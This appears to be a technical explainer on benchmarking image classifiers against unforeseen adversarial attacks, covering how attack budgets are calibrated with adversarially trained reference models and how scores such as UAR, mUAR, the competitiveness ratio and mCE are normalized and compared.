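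Models trained on an attack can then serve as references for judging other defenses. Dai and colleagues compared 16 defenses with reference models on CIFAR-10 and found that the defenses struggled most against attacks that move pixels. Averaged over budgets, the best defense reached only 38% of the reference models' accuracy against Elastic and 50% against StAdv.

Attacks that people notice about equally often can differ greatly in strength by this measure. Four of the five medium budgets in Laidlaw and colleagues' work are roughly matched in visibility, but models trained on those four attacks had 41.0% accuracy against L2, 55.7% against L∞, 65.3% against StAdv and 74.8% against JPEG. Calibrating by ATA would therefore give different budgets than calibrating by visibility.

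### From ATA values to budgets

Earlier in 2019, in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues proposed two principles for choosing budgets. The smallest budget should barely reduce the accuracy of a model trained on the attack, and the largest should reduce it substantially or confuse people. To show why this matters, they deliberately picked skewed ranges from their own results, which made L1 and Elastic look stronger than in the full results.

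In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues attach numbers to the principles and add a way of choosing six budgets per attack:

1. Find the smallest budget, ε_min. This is the largest budget at which a model trained on the attack stays within 3 points of 87%, roughly the accuracy of an ordinary model on clean pictures.
2. Find the largest budget, ε_max. This is the smallest budget at which the trained model's accuracy falls below 25% or the pictures confuse people.
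3. Train one model at ε_min and one at each doubling up to ε_max.
4. Test every model at every one of these budgets. The best accuracy at each budget is its ATA.
5. Choose the six budgets whose ATA values, taken in order, have the smallest summed absolute difference from the six values for L∞.

For Gabor, the range runs from 6.25 to 3,200, which makes ten budgets, ten models and 100 tests. There are 210 ways to choose six budgets from ten, and the closest match to L∞ is 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. (By the stated rule the range should have ended at 1,600, where the ATA is already below 25%.)

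The table shows the chosen budgets for ImageNet-100, each followed by its ATA in percent. The last column adds up the six differences from L∞, in percentage points.

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1: 84.6 | 2: 82.1 | 4: 76.2 | 8: 66.9 | 16: 40.1 | 32: 12.9 | – |
| Gabor | 6.25: 84.0 | 12.5: 79.8 | 25: 79.8 | 400: 66.2 | 800: 44.7 | 1600: 14.6 | 13.5 |
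| JPEG | 0.062: 85.0 | 0.125: 83.2 | 0.25: 79.3 | 0.5: 72.8 | 1: 34.8 | 2: 1.1 | 27.6 |
| L2 | 150: 85.0 | 300: 83.5 | 600: 79.6 | 1200: 72.6 | 2400: 59.1 | 4800: 19.9 | 36.9 |
| Elastic | 0.25: 85.9 | 0.5: 83.2 | 2: 78.1 | 4: 75.6 | 8: 57.0 | 16: 22.5 | 39.5 |
| L1 | 9562.5: 84.4 | 19,125: 82.7 | 76,500: 76.3 | 153,000: 68.9 | 306,000: 56.4 | 612,000: 36.1 | 42.4 |
| Snow | 0.0625: 84.0 | 0.125: 81.1 | 0.25: 77.7 | 2: 65.6 | 4: 59.5 | 8: 41.2 | 52.1 |
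| Fog | 128: 85.8 | 256: 83.8 | 512: 79.0 | 2048: 68.4 | 4096: 67.9 | 8192: 64.7 | 86.8 |

For Gabor, the differences are 0.6, 2.3, 3.6, 0.7, 4.6 and 1.7 points, so the match is good at every budget. For Fog, the first four differences are below 3 points, but the last two are 27.8 and 51.8. The procedure therefore matched fog to L∞ noise at mild strengths but not at high ones.

### Why some attacks don't match

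The mismatch for L2 comes mostly from the coarse spacing of the budgets. Its ATA falls from 59.1% to 19.9% when the budget doubles once, so no tested budget gives an ATA close to the 40.1% of L∞. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives an L2 budget of about 3,360 for an ATA of 40.1%. A tester could check this value with one more round of attacks and perhaps one more model.

A finer grid wouldn't help with Fog. Between budgets of 2,048 and 8,192, its ATA falls by less than 4 points, and no budget in the range brings it near 40.1%, let alone 12.9%. Fog's lowest ATA is far above the 25% threshold, so the range probably ended under the second condition, because thicker fog would have confused people. Kang and colleagues don't say which condition applied to which attack, so this is an inference, but it would also explain why L1 and Snow end at 36.1% and 41.2%. If it is right, the models had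 learned to classify images through nearly all the fog that a person can see through, and the attack cannot be made as hard as strong L∞ noise without losing the correct label.

The recognizability limit would explain where Fog's range ends, but not why the curve is so flat before that. Models may be good at learning to ignore fog, or the search may fail to use a larger budget, since ε scales the fog while the attacker still adjusts the same inputs. A much longer attack on the Fog-trained models, with several random starts, would help distinguish these two explanations.

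The smaller CIFAR-10 study shows similar gaps. Its range ends when the trained model's accuracy falls below 40% instead of 25%, because CIFAR-10 has fewer classes. The total difference from L∞ is 17.5 points for L2, 20.6 for L1, 38.5 for Elastic and 46.4 for JPEG. This order differs from ImageNet-100, where JPEG matched L∞ better than L1 or L2.

### Matching at a level that every attack reaches

Calibrating the other attacks against L∞ sets target ATA values that some of them can't reach. A tester who doesn't need six budgets could instead choose one ATA within every attack's range. On ImageNet-100, that shared range runs from 64.7%, Fog's minimum, to about 84%.

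The next table lists each attack's budget for an ATA of 70%. These values are interpolated from the published ATA table and do not appear in the paper.

| Attack | Nearest published budgets | Budget at an ATA of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4 and 8 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 1200 and 2400 | 1,370 |
| L1 | 76,500 and 153,000 | 138,000 |
| Elastic | 4 and 8 | 4.9 |
| JPEG | 0.5 and 1 | 0.53 |
| Fog | 512 and 2048 | 1,660 |
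| Snow | 0.25 and 2 | 0.94 |
| Gabor | 25 and 400 | 184 |

The last three budgets are rough because the published values used to interpolate them differ by a factor of 4 to 16. For these attacks, it would be best to test the existing models at each interpolated budget and adjust the budget based on the results.

For L∞ and L2, this method gives budgets of 6.3 and 1,370, close to the 5.7 and 1,510 found at 25% perceptibility. For JPEG, the budget is 0.53 at an ATA of 70%, about three and a half times the 0.149 found at 25% perceptibility. Models learn to withstand JPEG changes unusually well, so a tester has to make the changes much more visible before they are as hard to withstand as L∞ noise. Both budgets are valid, so a paper that calls its attacks "equally strong" needs to state which method it used to match them.

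### The training budget need not equal the test budget

When testing at a budget of ε, Kang and colleagues allow the reference model to be trained at a different budget, because this sometimes gives a higher accuracy than training at ε.

A large training budget is a poor choice for small attacks. The model trained on L∞ at a budget of 32 labels only 70.8% of clean pictures correctly, while the ATA at a budget of 1 is 84.6%. For large attacks, a model may need a training budget above the test budget. The size of each training distortion is random, so at a training budget of 8, only one in eight distortions is larger than 7. Distortions that large would be much more common at a training budget of 16.

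The CIFAR-10 results of Laidlaw and colleagues show how much the training budget can matter. Their defense, Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT), trains on images bounded by LPIPS distance and never uses StAdv or ReColorAdv. To their surprise, it beat models trained specifically on those two attacks. They suspected that a wider range of changes in training helps a model withstand the same attack on new pictures, so they retrained the attack-specific models with twice the budget and kept the test budgets the same.

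| Test attack | Reference trained at the test budget | Reference trained at twice the test budget | PAT-self | PAT-AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 53.9% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 64.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 65.0% | 81.2% | 71.0% | 67.5% |

PAT-AlexNet's 64.5% accuracy against StAdv is 120% of the ordinary reference but only 85% of the stronger one. It appears to withstand warps better than a model trained on them when compared with the ordinary reference, but the stronger reference shows that it is a good defense that still falls short of direct training. The stronger reference is the right one to use because the reference should measure how much accuracy a model can attain. The stronger reference also lost little accuracy on clean pictures, falling from 86.2% to 83.9%.

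The real maximum may be higher still, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried only one larger training budget for each attack, and accuracy might keep rising at three or four times the test budget. A score above 100% proves that the reference is not the best attainable, but the reference can fall short even when no model scores above 100%.

The same weakness affects the top end of the ATA table, because the procedure trains only up to ε_max. If training at twice the test budget helps, the ATA at ε_max is too low. But a larger training budget might not help there, because training can break down. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues had difficulty training against L1 and L2 attacks larger than those they report, and left those runs out.

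Dai and colleagues train each reference model on the exact attack it will face, so their reference accuracies for warps may be too low for the same reason. If so, even the 50% they report for the best defense against StAdv is too high.

Training images can also exceed the nominal budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained PAT-self on CIFAR-10 at an LPIPS budget of 0.5, they let images overshoot it because projecting them back takes time. That model kept 46.4% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 17.9% for a model trained with projection at the same nominal budget. A reference model's description should therefore specify whether its training attack enforces the budget.

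### One budget, two reference accuracies

A reference accuracy also depends on how the testers run the attack. Kang et al. and Laidlaw et al. both trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100, and three of their budgets are the same.

| Attack and budget | ATA of Kang and colleagues | Reference accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4 | 76.2% | 55.7% | 20.5 |
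| L2, 1200 | 72.6% | 41.0% | 31.6 |
| JPEG, 0.125 | 83.2% | 74.8% | 8.4 |

Several differences in method probably contribute. Kang and colleagues give the attacker the harder goal of reaching one particular wrong class, and they keep the best of several training budgets. They also use PGD, while Laidlaw and colleagues test L∞ and L2 with AutoAttack.

The gaps are unequal, so no constant correction can convert one set of values into the other. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, PAT-self scored 37.7% against this L2 attack, which is 92% of their own reference but 52% of Kang and colleagues' ATA. Only the first percentage is meaningful, because the defense and the reference faced the same attack. A tester who changes the search algorithm, the number of steps or the attacker's goal has to retest the reference models but not necessarily retrain them, although models trained on weak attacks may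 do badly against stronger ones.

### Architecture and training data

Using a reference model with the same architecture as the defense isolates the effect of the training method, while using a fixed reference model puts scores from different papers on the same scale. Kang and colleagues use a fixed reference and recommend their ResNet-50 and ResNet-56 values even for defenses with other architectures. Dai and colleagues use ResNet-18, which takes less compute to train, and point out that a better architecture can then also raise a defense's score. With a fixed reference, a large network can score above 100% even if nothing is wrong with the reference, because the score is relative to the best result attainable with the smaller network.

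It is hard to predict how much a larger reference model would change the results. Dai and colleagues used PAT to train four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10. The two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher clean accuracy and came closer to the reference accuracies over the whole set of attacks than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit to the attack they train on. Such overfitting would hurt a defense on held-out attacks but might help a reference model, which only has to withstand its own attack.

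Extra training data raises the same problem. On Dai and colleagues' leaderboard, the two defenses that best combined average robustness and clean accuracy both used additional data. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic pictures to a ResNet-18's training data, its clean accuracy and average robustness rose significantly. If a defense is trained on those pictures and the reference isn't, part of the defense's score comes from the data. The tester can train a second set of references with the same data, or at least put defenses that used extra data in a separate comparison.

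Unequal progress between attack families can distort calibration in a similar way. Under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Laidlaw and colleagues kept 49.0% accuracy. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached 73.71% with a model from their scaling study. Researchers have done far less work on warps and fog. A table that used the record model for L∞ and an ordinary ResNet-50 for StAdv would make L∞ look about 25 points easier, only because researchers have worked on it more. Calibration needs reference models trained with the same recipe and effort for every attack, even if better models exist for some.

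### Random variation

ATA values vary with the test pictures and the random seed used in training, so they are less precise than their tenths of a point suggest. The ImageNet-100 validation set has 5,000 pictures, so an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points from the choice of pictures alone. Kang and colleagues repeated part of their study with different seeds and found only minor deviations. Differences of a point or two between attacks are still too small to matter.

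Keeping the best of several models raises the accuracy estimate slightly, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If ten models were equally good and their measured accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would score about 1.5 points above the average. Retesting the chosen model on pictures that weren't used to choose it removes the part of this error that comes from the pictures. Dai and colleagues instead average three training runs, which avoids this error but estimates the accuracy of a typical run rather than the best one.

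### How a faulty reference distorts the calibration

Faults in the test attack and faults in the reference model's training have different effects. The table covers the case where the tester uses the reference accuracy both to choose budgets and to judge defenses.

| Fault | Reference accuracy | Matched budget | Defense's share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak search in the test attack | too high | too large | wrong in either direction |
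| Weak search in the training attack only | too low | too small | too high |
| Reference trained at an unsuitable budget | too low | too small | too high |
| Reference has data or capacity that the defenses lack | higher than the defenses can attain | too large for them | too low |

The Elastic attack shows how a weak search could inflate a budget. In their earlier paper, Kang and colleagues trained with 30 steps and tested with 100, and said they were not confident that this fully solved the optimization. In the later ATA table, which uses 200 test steps, Elastic needs a budget of about 11.2 pixels to match L∞'s ATA of 40.1%. If a better search lowered Elastic's ATA by 10 points at both 8 and 16 pixels, the matched budget would fall to about 9.2 pixels. A tester using the weaker search would therefore allow about 20% more displacement than necessary, and people would see a stronger warp.

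A weak test attack raises the measured accuracy of both the defense and the reference, so the errors may partly cancel, but they don't have to. For example, if a thorough attack leaves the reference at 60% accuracy and the defense at 30%, the defense reaches half the reference's accuracy. If a weak attack leaves them at 75% and 60%, the defense appears to reach 80%. This can happen when the defense makes gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model more robust.

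Running every attack on every model makes badly trained reference models easier to detect. A model trained on an attack should normally withstand it better than models trained on something else. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) contains an exception. Two models trained on Snow with different strengths of regularization (a penalty added during training) kept 57.0% and 62.9% accuracy against Snow. Against the same attack, models trained on Elastic kept 88% and models trained on StAdv kept about 80%.

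If the better Snow-trained model were the reference, an Elastic-trained model would score 140%. The Snow training may have gone wrong, or the Snow attack may search poorly on models that weren't trained against it. Snow lowered one Elastic-trained model's accuracy to only 1.6 points below its clean accuracy, which supports the second explanation. Either way, the tester shouldn't use those numbers to set a Snow budget before attacking all the models with a stronger search.

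The tester can also check which training budget gave the highest accuracy. If it was the largest budget tried, an even larger one may give higher accuracy, and the tester should train at least one more model there. If it was a middle budget and accuracy falls on both sides, the sweep has probably gone far enough.

### The cost of reference models

Training takes most of the compute. Kang and colleagues trained 48 adversarial models for eight attacks, using machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) for ImageNet-100. They don't give the total time, but Laidlaw and colleagues report that one PAT-self model on ImageNet-100 took about five days on four GPUs, or 20 GPU-days. Ordinary adversarial training takes somewhat less compute. If each model took 10 to 20 GPU-days, 48 models would take roughly 500 to 1,000 GPU-days on similar hardware. Training against Elastic takes more compute than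 training against most other attacks because it uses extra training steps.

Training takes far less compute on CIFAR-10, where PAT-self took about 12 hours on a single GPU. But the number of models can grow quickly. Dai and colleagues cover nine attacks at 20 budgets with three runs each, which comes to 540 reference models if every budget has its own. They limit their leaderboard to CIFAR-10 partly because the evaluation itself would take too much compute on ImageNet.

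Testing a reference model once takes about 1% as much compute as training a new one, so there is little reason not to test every reference model at every budget. A 200-step attack on 5,000 pictures takes about a million forward and backward passes through the network, while training on ImageNet-100 for 90 epochs with a 10-step attack takes more than 100 million.

### Cheaper estimates

Reusing published ATA values takes the least computation. Kang and colleagues provide theirs so that a tester can score a new defense on an attack with six evaluations and no adversarial training. This works only if the tester uses the same attack code, dataset, number of steps and targeted goal. The older values can't serve as references for the 2023 revision of the benchmark because its attacks are mostly new.

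A tester who needs new references can get a first estimate by training a single model per attack at a large budget. For each of the eight attacks Kang and colleagues tested, the best single model's accuracies, summed over six budgets, came to more than 80% of the summed ATA, and often more than 90%. For L∞, the model trained at a budget of 16 reached 89%. However, a single model understates the reference accuracy, especially at small budgets.

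From there, the tester can search for a better training budget without covering the whole grid:

1. Train one model at the test budget and one at twice that budget.
2. If the second is better, train another at four times the budget. If not, train one at half the budget.
3. Stop when accuracy falls on both sides of the best model.

The search usually takes three or four models per test budget, and neighboring test budgets can share them. If accuracy rises and falls more than once as the training budget grows, the search may miss the best model, so running the full grid for at least one attack is a useful check.

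It also helps to count every available model as a candidate reference, whatever it trained on. The definition of attack strength by Dai and colleagues doesn't require the best model to have trained on the attack. On CIFAR-10, counting every model would have raised the StAdv reference from 53.9% to at least 64.5% before anyone trained at twice the budget. The candidates should come from a fixed list published with the results, or each new defense could change the scores of all the earlier ones.

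Candidate reference models already exist for the pixel norms. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, came with more than 80 downloadable robust models. These can be used to check whether an L∞ or L2 reference is far below what others have reached, but they can't supply matching references for Fog, Snow or Elastic.

The compute needed to train reference models and run tests also limits how many attacks and budgets a benchmark can include. In *Position*, Dai and colleagues point out that the 2023 benchmark of Kang and colleagues evaluates only its eight core attacks to keep the compute for ImageNet testing manageable. They list evaluation that is more reliable and takes less compute as an open problem. When compute is limited, well-trained reference models for four attacks are more useful than poorly trained ones for eight.

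## Turning raw accuracies into normalized scores

Suppose a defense keeps 30% accuracy against both L2 and JPEG attacks at the medium budgets of Laidlaw and colleagues. Models trained on those attacks reached 41.0% against L2 and 74.8% against JPEG, so the defense has 73% of the attainable accuracy against L2 but only 40% against JPEG. Dividing by a reference value in this way is called normalization. With many attacks and budgets, the tester also has to combine the results into one score, and that score depends on whether the tester averages before or after dividing.

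### UAR and mUAR

Kang and colleagues add up first and divide afterwards. Their Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) for an attack A uses the six budgets calibrated for that attack:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

For JPEG on ImageNet-100, the six ATA values add up to 356.2. A defense whose six accuracies add up to 178.1 therefore has a UAR of 50. (Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *advex-uar*, their code for computing the score, leave out the factor of 100, so the same defense scores 0.5 there.)

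The mean score, mUAR, averages the UAR over six attacks:

mUAR = (1/6) × [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)]

It leaves out L∞ and L2 because many defenses train on them. Kang and colleagues advise against training on any of the remaining six attacks.

### MultiRobustBench and the competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues divide each accuracy before averaging. Their benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tests defenses on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks: L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, Elastic, two versions of JPEG, and an LPIPS attack that counts as successful if either PPGD or LPA succeeds. Each attack has 20 strengths, and clean images count as one more setting, for a total of 181.

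For an attack P at one strength, acc(h, P) is the accuracy of the defense h, and acc\*(P) is the best accuracy that any model in the class under study can reach. The competitiveness ratio (CR) has an average and a worst-case form:

CR-average = 100 × mean over P of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)

CR-worst = 100 × minimum over P of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)

Nobody knows acc\*(P), so Dai and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

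1. Train a ResNet-18 adversarially on the attack for 100 epochs, with 20 attack steps per update in most cases.
2. Keep the version from the epoch with the highest accuracy under attack on the test set.
3. Repeat with two more training runs.
4. Average the three accuracies.

The estimate for clean pictures comes from three models trained without any attack. Choosing the epoch on the test set makes the estimates slightly too high. Training only at the test strength can make them too low, since StAdv models did better when trained at twice their test budget.

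To save time, Dai and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest strength at which the model mislabels each picture. This takes about five attacks per picture, instead of one at each of the 20 strengths. The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one strength also succeeds at every larger one. The resulting accuracy therefore can't rise as strength increases, so testers can no longer use such a rise as a sign that the attack is poorly optimized.

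The strengths are evenly spaced, whereas most of Kang and colleagues' budgets double from one to the next. The L∞ strengths run from 0.005 to 0.1, and 14 of the 20 are above 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. For L2, 16 of the 20 are above the common budget of 0.5. CR-average therefore measures performance against these two attacks mostly at strengths above those usually used to train defenses.

### Dividing sums or averaging ratios

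The two invented defenses below show how much the methods can differ. The ATA values are real values for JPEG on ImageNet-100, and all figures are percentages.

| JPEG budget | ATA | Defense A: accuracy | Defense A: ratio | Defense B: accuracy | Defense B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 85.0 | 80 | 94 | 70 | 82 |
| 0.125 | 83.2 | 75 | 90 | 65 | 78 |
| 0.25 | 79.3 | 65 | 82 | 58 | 73 |
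| 0.5 | 72.8 | 50 | 69 | 45 | 62 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 10 | 29 | 20 | 57 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 200 |
| Score from dividing sums (UAR) | | | 78.6 | | 73.0 |
| Score from averaging ratios | | | 60.6 | | 92.2 |

Defense A scores almost 6 points higher than B if the tester divides sums, but more than 31 points lower if the tester averages ratios. Without the last budget, the average ratios would be 72.7 for A and 70.6 for B, so A would win under both methods.

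At that budget, B's accuracy is 1.1 points above the ATA, which adds 1.1/356.2, or about 0.3 points, to B's UAR. The same 1.1 points add 100 points to B's ratio at that budget, which raises its average ratio by almost 17 points.

UAR is also an average of ratios, but it weights each budget by its share of the summed ATA. For JPEG, the weights are 24%, 23%, 22%, 20%, 10% and 0.3%, whereas a plain average gives every budget a weight of 17%. One more point of accuracy at any budget adds 0.28 to the UAR, but it adds 0.2 to the plain average at the smallest budget and 15 at the largest.

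Most defenses fall further behind the reference as attacks get stronger, so dividing sums usually gives a higher score than averaging ratios. Dai and colleagues computed both versions for their benchmark and found this pattern. They chose to average ratios because this compares the defense with the best attainable accuracy on each attack. They also note that their sum-based version is the same as UAR when applied to a single attack.

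mUAR and CR-average differ mainly in how they weight budgets within one attack. Dai and colleagues object that mUAR can still be biased by differences in difficulty because it gives every attack equal weight. But CR-average also gives its nine attacks equal weight, with 20 strengths each, and mUAR already divides by each attack's own reference, so the objection isn't a strong reason to prefer CR-average.

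A tester can shift the weights in both scores by adding similar attacks. MultiRobustBench has two JPEG attacks and one color attack, so compression counts twice as much as color. Averaging within each family and then across families would avoid this.

### Ratios when the reference is close to chance

ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, so a program that gives every image the same label is right 1% of the time under any attack. At JPEG's largest budget, the program's accuracy would be 91% of the 1.1% ATA. Its UAR against JPEG would be 1.7. Kang and colleagues report a UAR of 1.8 against JPEG for an ordinary ResNet-50, so that network withstands JPEG attacks hardly better than the program does.

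Ratios with such small denominators are also imprecise. With 5,000 test images, an ATA of 1.1% represents 55 correct answers and has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points. With that error alone, defense B's ratio could be anywhere from about 160% to 270%.

The worst-case ratio is even more sensitive, because a single budget determines it. At very strong budgets, a few correct pictures can decide whether it is respectable or zero. Defense B's worst-case ratio is 57%, from the second-largest budget. If B had failed on all 5,000 pictures at the largest budget instead of getting 110 right, the ratio would be 0%. Defense A's is 0% because it did fail on every picture at that budget, where even the reference fails on nearly all of them.

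Dai and colleagues introduced the division to solve a different problem. Many papers count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a set. If one attack reduces even the best model to chance accuracy, no defense can score above chance on the whole set, however well it withstands the other attacks. Dividing by the best attainable accuracy corrects for this, but the score then depends on a ratio of two numbers near chance.

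A simple remedy is to leave out budgets where the reference is less than, say, 10 points above chance. This would remove JPEG's largest budget on ImageNet-100 and keep all the others in the table of ATA values. The tester should choose the cutoff before looking at any defense's results. In MultiRobustBench, a ratio of 200% instead of 100% at one strength adds only about half a point to CR-average, which is an average over 181 values.

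A low CR-worst can reflect a real failure of the defense rather than near-chance references. The highest CR-worst on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2023 was 3.30, so the leading defense must have had an accuracy of 3.3% or less against some attack. A program that always gives the same label has 10% accuracy under every attack, and so a CR-worst of at least 10.

### Scores above 100

Extra training data can push a defense's score above 100, as can a poorly trained reference or a larger network. Kang and colleagues tested networks trained on all of ImageNet, limiting their answers to the 100 classes in ImageNet-100. Their ResNet-50 labeled 94.2% of the clean pictures correctly, compared with 86.7% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-100 alone. At Elastic's smallest budget, the ATA is 85.9%, so a network with 94.2% clean accuracy could have a ratio of up to 110% without any training against attacks.

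Capping ratios at 100 keeps one budget from dominating the average, but it hides evidence that the reference is weak. It's better to report the uncapped ratio and add any model that scores above 100 to the next version of the reference list.

A score of 100 isn't a realistic target for one model either, because the ATA takes the best model at each budget. Kang and colleagues describe a score near 100 as comparable to that of a defense that knew the attack in advance, but even the best single model trained on L∞ scored only 89.1 against L∞. A defense that scores 80 against an attack it has never seen is therefore closer to a model trained on that attack than it looks from the 20-point gap to 100.

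### Clean accuracy in the score

At the smallest calibrated budgets, an attack does little damage to a model trained against it, so accuracy there mostly reflects how well the defense labels clean images. These budgets weigh heavily in UAR, with the three smallest supplying between 55% (Fog) and 69% (JPEG) of the summed ATA.

Mistakes on clean pictures can noticeably lower a model's UAR. The model that Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ at a budget of 32 labels 70.8% of clean pictures correctly, and its accuracy under attack can hardly be higher than that. The ATA values at the three smallest L∞ budgets are 84.6%, 82.1% and 76.2%, so the model would fall 30.5 points short in total even if the attack caused no further mistakes. This shortfall takes 8.4 points off its UAR. Its actual UAR is 88.1, so mistakes on clean pictures account for most of the 11.9 points separating it from 100.

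CR-average also depends heavily on clean accuracy. Clean pictures count for only 1/181 of the score, but accuracy at the weakest strengths of all nine attacks is close to clean accuracy.

This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a defense that mislabels clean pictures is less useful. But a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a defense lost points to attacks or to clean errors. Printing clean accuracy beside the score, as Kang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both do, at least shows how much accuracy the attacks could have removed. An undefended model's score is also useful as a baseline. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, normal training on ImageNet-100 gave an mUAR of 14.0, so a defense with an mUAR of 20 has added only 6 points.

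### Dividing by an undefended baseline

An existing undefended network can serve as the baseline at no training cost. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used one for ImageNet-C, their collection of 15 random corruptions at five severities. They compare errors, so lower is better. For a classifier f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

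CE(f, c) = [E₁(f, c) + … + E₅(f, c)] / [E₁(AlexNet, c) + … + E₅(AlexNet, c)]

where E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE). Like UAR, CE divides one sum by another. A value above 100 is no sign of a faulty reference here, since it only means that the classifier did worse than AlexNet.

Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to correct for difficulty, because fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. This assumes that AlexNet's errors measure how hard a corruption is in general. Results from SqueezeNet, another small network, give some reason to doubt that assumption. SqueezeNet's clean error (41.8%) is close to AlexNet's (43.5%), but its corruption errors range from 97 for fog and brightness to 134 for JPEG compression.

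Using SqueezeNet instead of AlexNet as the baseline would change which corruptions look difficult for other networks. With AlexNet as the baseline, ResNet-50 scores 57 on brightness and 77 on JPEG, so it seems much weaker on JPEG. Dividing these scores by SqueezeNet's values gives 57/0.97, or 59, for brightness and 77/1.34, or 57, for JPEG, so ResNet-50 no longer seems weaker on JPEG.

The choice of baseline may affect how classifiers rank, because each baseline gives the corruptions different weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one with 100% error, which turns the mCE into a plain average of error rates. That's true if the only aim is to put all classifiers on one scale. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sets a good example by reporting the plain average error next to the mCE. It also helpfully identifies which published AlexNet values it used, because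 papers had processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways.

An undefended baseline works much worse for optimized attacks. In the 2023 benchmark of Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 is 6.3% accurate against Wood, 4.4% against Elastic, and less than 1% against the other six core attacks. Its error rates are therefore between 93.7% and 100%, so dividing by them barely changes the results. Dividing by its accuracy is impossible for JPEG and Kaleidoscope, where it is 0.0%.

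Comparing errors instead of accuracies also gives more weight to small budgets. Suppose a defense has 70% accuracy at JPEG's smallest budget, where the ATA is 85%. Its error is 30%, twice the reference's 15%. At the largest budget, a defense that gets every image wrong has an error of 100%, only 1% more than the reference's 98.9%, although its accuracy ratio is zero. Dai and colleagues' formal definition of success requires the error ratio to stay below a chosen threshold, but their published scores use accuracy ratios, so a defense can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

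### Subtracting clean error

Another way to deal with clean errors is to measure only the damage the distortion adds. Hendrycks and Dietterich do this with the relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error at every severity before dividing:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E_s(f, c) − E_clean(f)] / Σ [E_s(AlexNet, c) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The choice of score affects whether their results seem to show progress. The mCE falls from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a clear improvement, but their relative scores suggest that robustness itself declined from AlexNet to ResNet. Much of the gain in mCE came from better clean accuracy. For example, ResNet-50's clean error is 55% of AlexNet's, and its corruption error for brightness is almost the same proportion, at 57%.

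*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) takes the difference between clean and distorted error at five severities and combines the results, without dividing by any baseline. The printed formula subtracts the distorted error from the clean error, so greater damage gives a more negative number. The method is easy to compute and explain, but it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between distortions.

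Any score based on subtraction can favor a classifier that makes more errors. Suppose one classifier's error rises from 10% to 40% under fog and another's from 60% to 70%. The second loses only 10 points, against 30 for the first, but it is wrong far more often with or without fog. The program that labels everything "chow chow" loses nothing, so it gets a perfect score. A tester should therefore use the difference from clean accuracy only to compare classifiers whose clean accuracy is similar.

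### Plain accuracy at calibrated budgets

If the tester has already chosen budgets that give every attack the same ATA, normalization doesn't change how the defenses rank. For example, if every ATA is 70%, normalizing divides every accuracy by 0.7, so UAR, the average ratio and plain accuracy all produce the same ranking. The choice of formula matters only to the extent that ATAs differ between attacks.

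When budgets are matched by visibility or recognizability, some attacks are still harder to defend against than others, so plain accuracy reflects the difficulty of each attack as well as the quality of the defense. Kaufmann and colleagues accepted this in 2023, when they replaced mUAR with UA2, a plain average over eight attacks. Such an average can hide large differences between models. In their results, DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabeled pictures, has a UA2 of 27.7%, and a smaller network of a similar type, adversarially trained on L∞, has 25.8%. DINOv2 leads by 38.1 points against Kaleidoscope (46.2% to 8.1%) but trails by 38.3 against JPEG (14.3% to 52.6%), and these differences nearly cancel in the average.

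The effects of Kaleidoscope and JPEG on the comparison would no longer cancel if the attainable accuracies differed. If models could reach 50% against Kaleidoscope and 80% against JPEG, normalizing these two attacks would move the eight-attack average by about 3.5 points in DINOv2's favor. If those accuracies were swapped, the average would move about as far in the other network's favor. Either shift would exceed the 1.9-point gap between the models. The paper gives no reference accuracies for these attacks, so readers can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

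Plain accuracy still has advantages. It needs no reference models, it can't exceed 100%, and finding a better reference later won't change old scores. It also gives a practical measure of how many pictures a classifier labels correctly under a given distortion.

### Reference error as a common axis

Reference models can also put all attacks on one scale of difficulty without averaging them. Dai and colleagues do this with their attack strength function s(P), the lowest attainable error against an attack P, which they estimate with their ResNet-18 references. An L2 attack and a warp that both leave the reference with a 40% error have the same strength on this scale, even though their budgets can't be compared directly.

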